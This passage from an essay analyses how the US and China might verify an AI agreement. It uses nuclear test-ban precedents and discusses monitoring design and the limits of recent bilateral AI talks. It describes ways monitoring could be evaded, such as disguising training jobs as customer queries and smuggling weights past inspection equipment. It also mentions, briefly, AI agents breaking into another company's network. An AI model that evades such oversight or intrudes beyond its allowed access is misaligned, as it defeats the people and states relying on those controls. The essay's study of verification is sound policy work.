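In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three inspections a year in the Soviet Union to support a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States was asking for seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. The treaty agreed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures that came from an instrument.

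He argues that doubt and secrecy are likely to make each other worse in AI. Suppose China agrees to report the total use of its AI chips every day. American analysts could combine the reports with satellite pictures, electricity data and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. China would expect this, and would also expect the analysts to go back over the old reports with better AI tools in five years. So it offers monthly figures instead. American officials can then no longer be confident of spotting a large run before it finishes, and opponents of the agreement say nobody can verify it. To satisfy them, Washington asks for visits as well as daily figures, which makes China more suspicious than it was at the start.

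A better monitoring instrument can reduce the room for agreement that Coe and Vaynman describe, because critics demand more openness while the data centre's operator will tolerate less. Improvements in AI also make cheating easier to hide, so both sides have reason to keep revisiting how much openness is enough.

Technical doubts can be real and still serve a political purpose. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban used to stress that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method could work, but it required the right geology and a lot of digging that others might notice. Someone will always be able to describe a way to evade a limit on computing, too. Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test such evasions under conditions agreed beforehand. The panel would publish how likely each was to succeed but keep the methods secret.

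Daley's main requirement for the monitoring itself is "filterability". The system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else it picks up, and the operator should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, because a promise from inspectors to ignore the rest isn't enough. An information barrier meets this requirement for a single measurement of a warhead, but Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone can meet it for a large data centre under attack from a state.

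The Glass Perimeter comes fairly close to meeting this requirement in theory. The operator sees every hash and verdict that goes out and can recalculate them. However, if each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes shows roughly how busy the data centre is. The operator could disguise this by sending filler at quiet times, as long as the auditors could recognise it as filler. The random audits would reveal little, since the verdict is nearly always the same.

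Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured how much information six narrow verification tasks revealed and found ways to reduce it. This is encouraging for the design of individual checks, but it doesn't show that a whole inspection system would hold up against a state that collected answers for years and combined them with its own intelligence, and Daley doesn't claim that it does.

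The feedback he describes is a risk for any agreement that relies on sharing data, but it isn't inevitable. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. Better measurement made agreement easier there, partly because both sides had tried out the instruments and knew what they revealed. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI before negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but an agreement on AI could not wait nearly that long.

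A monitoring system that detects a forbidden training run only after the operator has trained and copied the model gives the other side no warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge a suspicious result, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or the loss of some access to the other country's market.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

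The two governments are far from an agreement of this kind. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A planned exchange of testing practices was announced in November. None of these steps limits what either country may train or opens a data centre to inspection.

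US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping that promise.

An incident channel can be useful without verification. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might not believe this, but it could at least consider the explanation before responding. Washington would be admitting to a loss of control, but the victim would probably have noticed the intrusion anyway.

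Exchanging testing practices needs more care. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating on safety: it might make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival in particular, expose national secrets, or give one side a chance to sabotage something the other relies on. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This technique began as safety research but also made models much more useful. An exchange that went beyond testing into training methods could therefore reveal a good deal.

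Some parts of testing are more sensitive than others. The two sides could safely compare how many attempts testers should make, how to record failures and how to keep questions out of training data. Scores for each country's best models are more sensitive because they show who is ahead. The questions in tests for biological or nuclear weapons skills are the most dangerous to exchange, and Bucknall and colleagues single out such tests as a possible source of leaks about national security. The announced plan would leak least if the two sides shared only testing procedures.

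Bucknall and colleagues find shared protocols and verification research the most suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. The case for verification research is strong, since a monitoring device is useful to its inventor only if the other side understands it well enough to accept it. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, are a partial precedent. The United States shared their basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It lost little, because the early locks were simple and it wanted Soviet weapons to be secure too.

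Joint work on verification could let either side learn where the system is weak or hide a flaw in a shared part. The Glass Perimeter limits the second risk by having each government supply its own computers. American and Chinese engineers could start with one sealed room and a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1, so that a leak would reveal neither side's secrets. Each team could then try to smuggle the weights out past the other's equipment and to disguise a training job as customers' questions.
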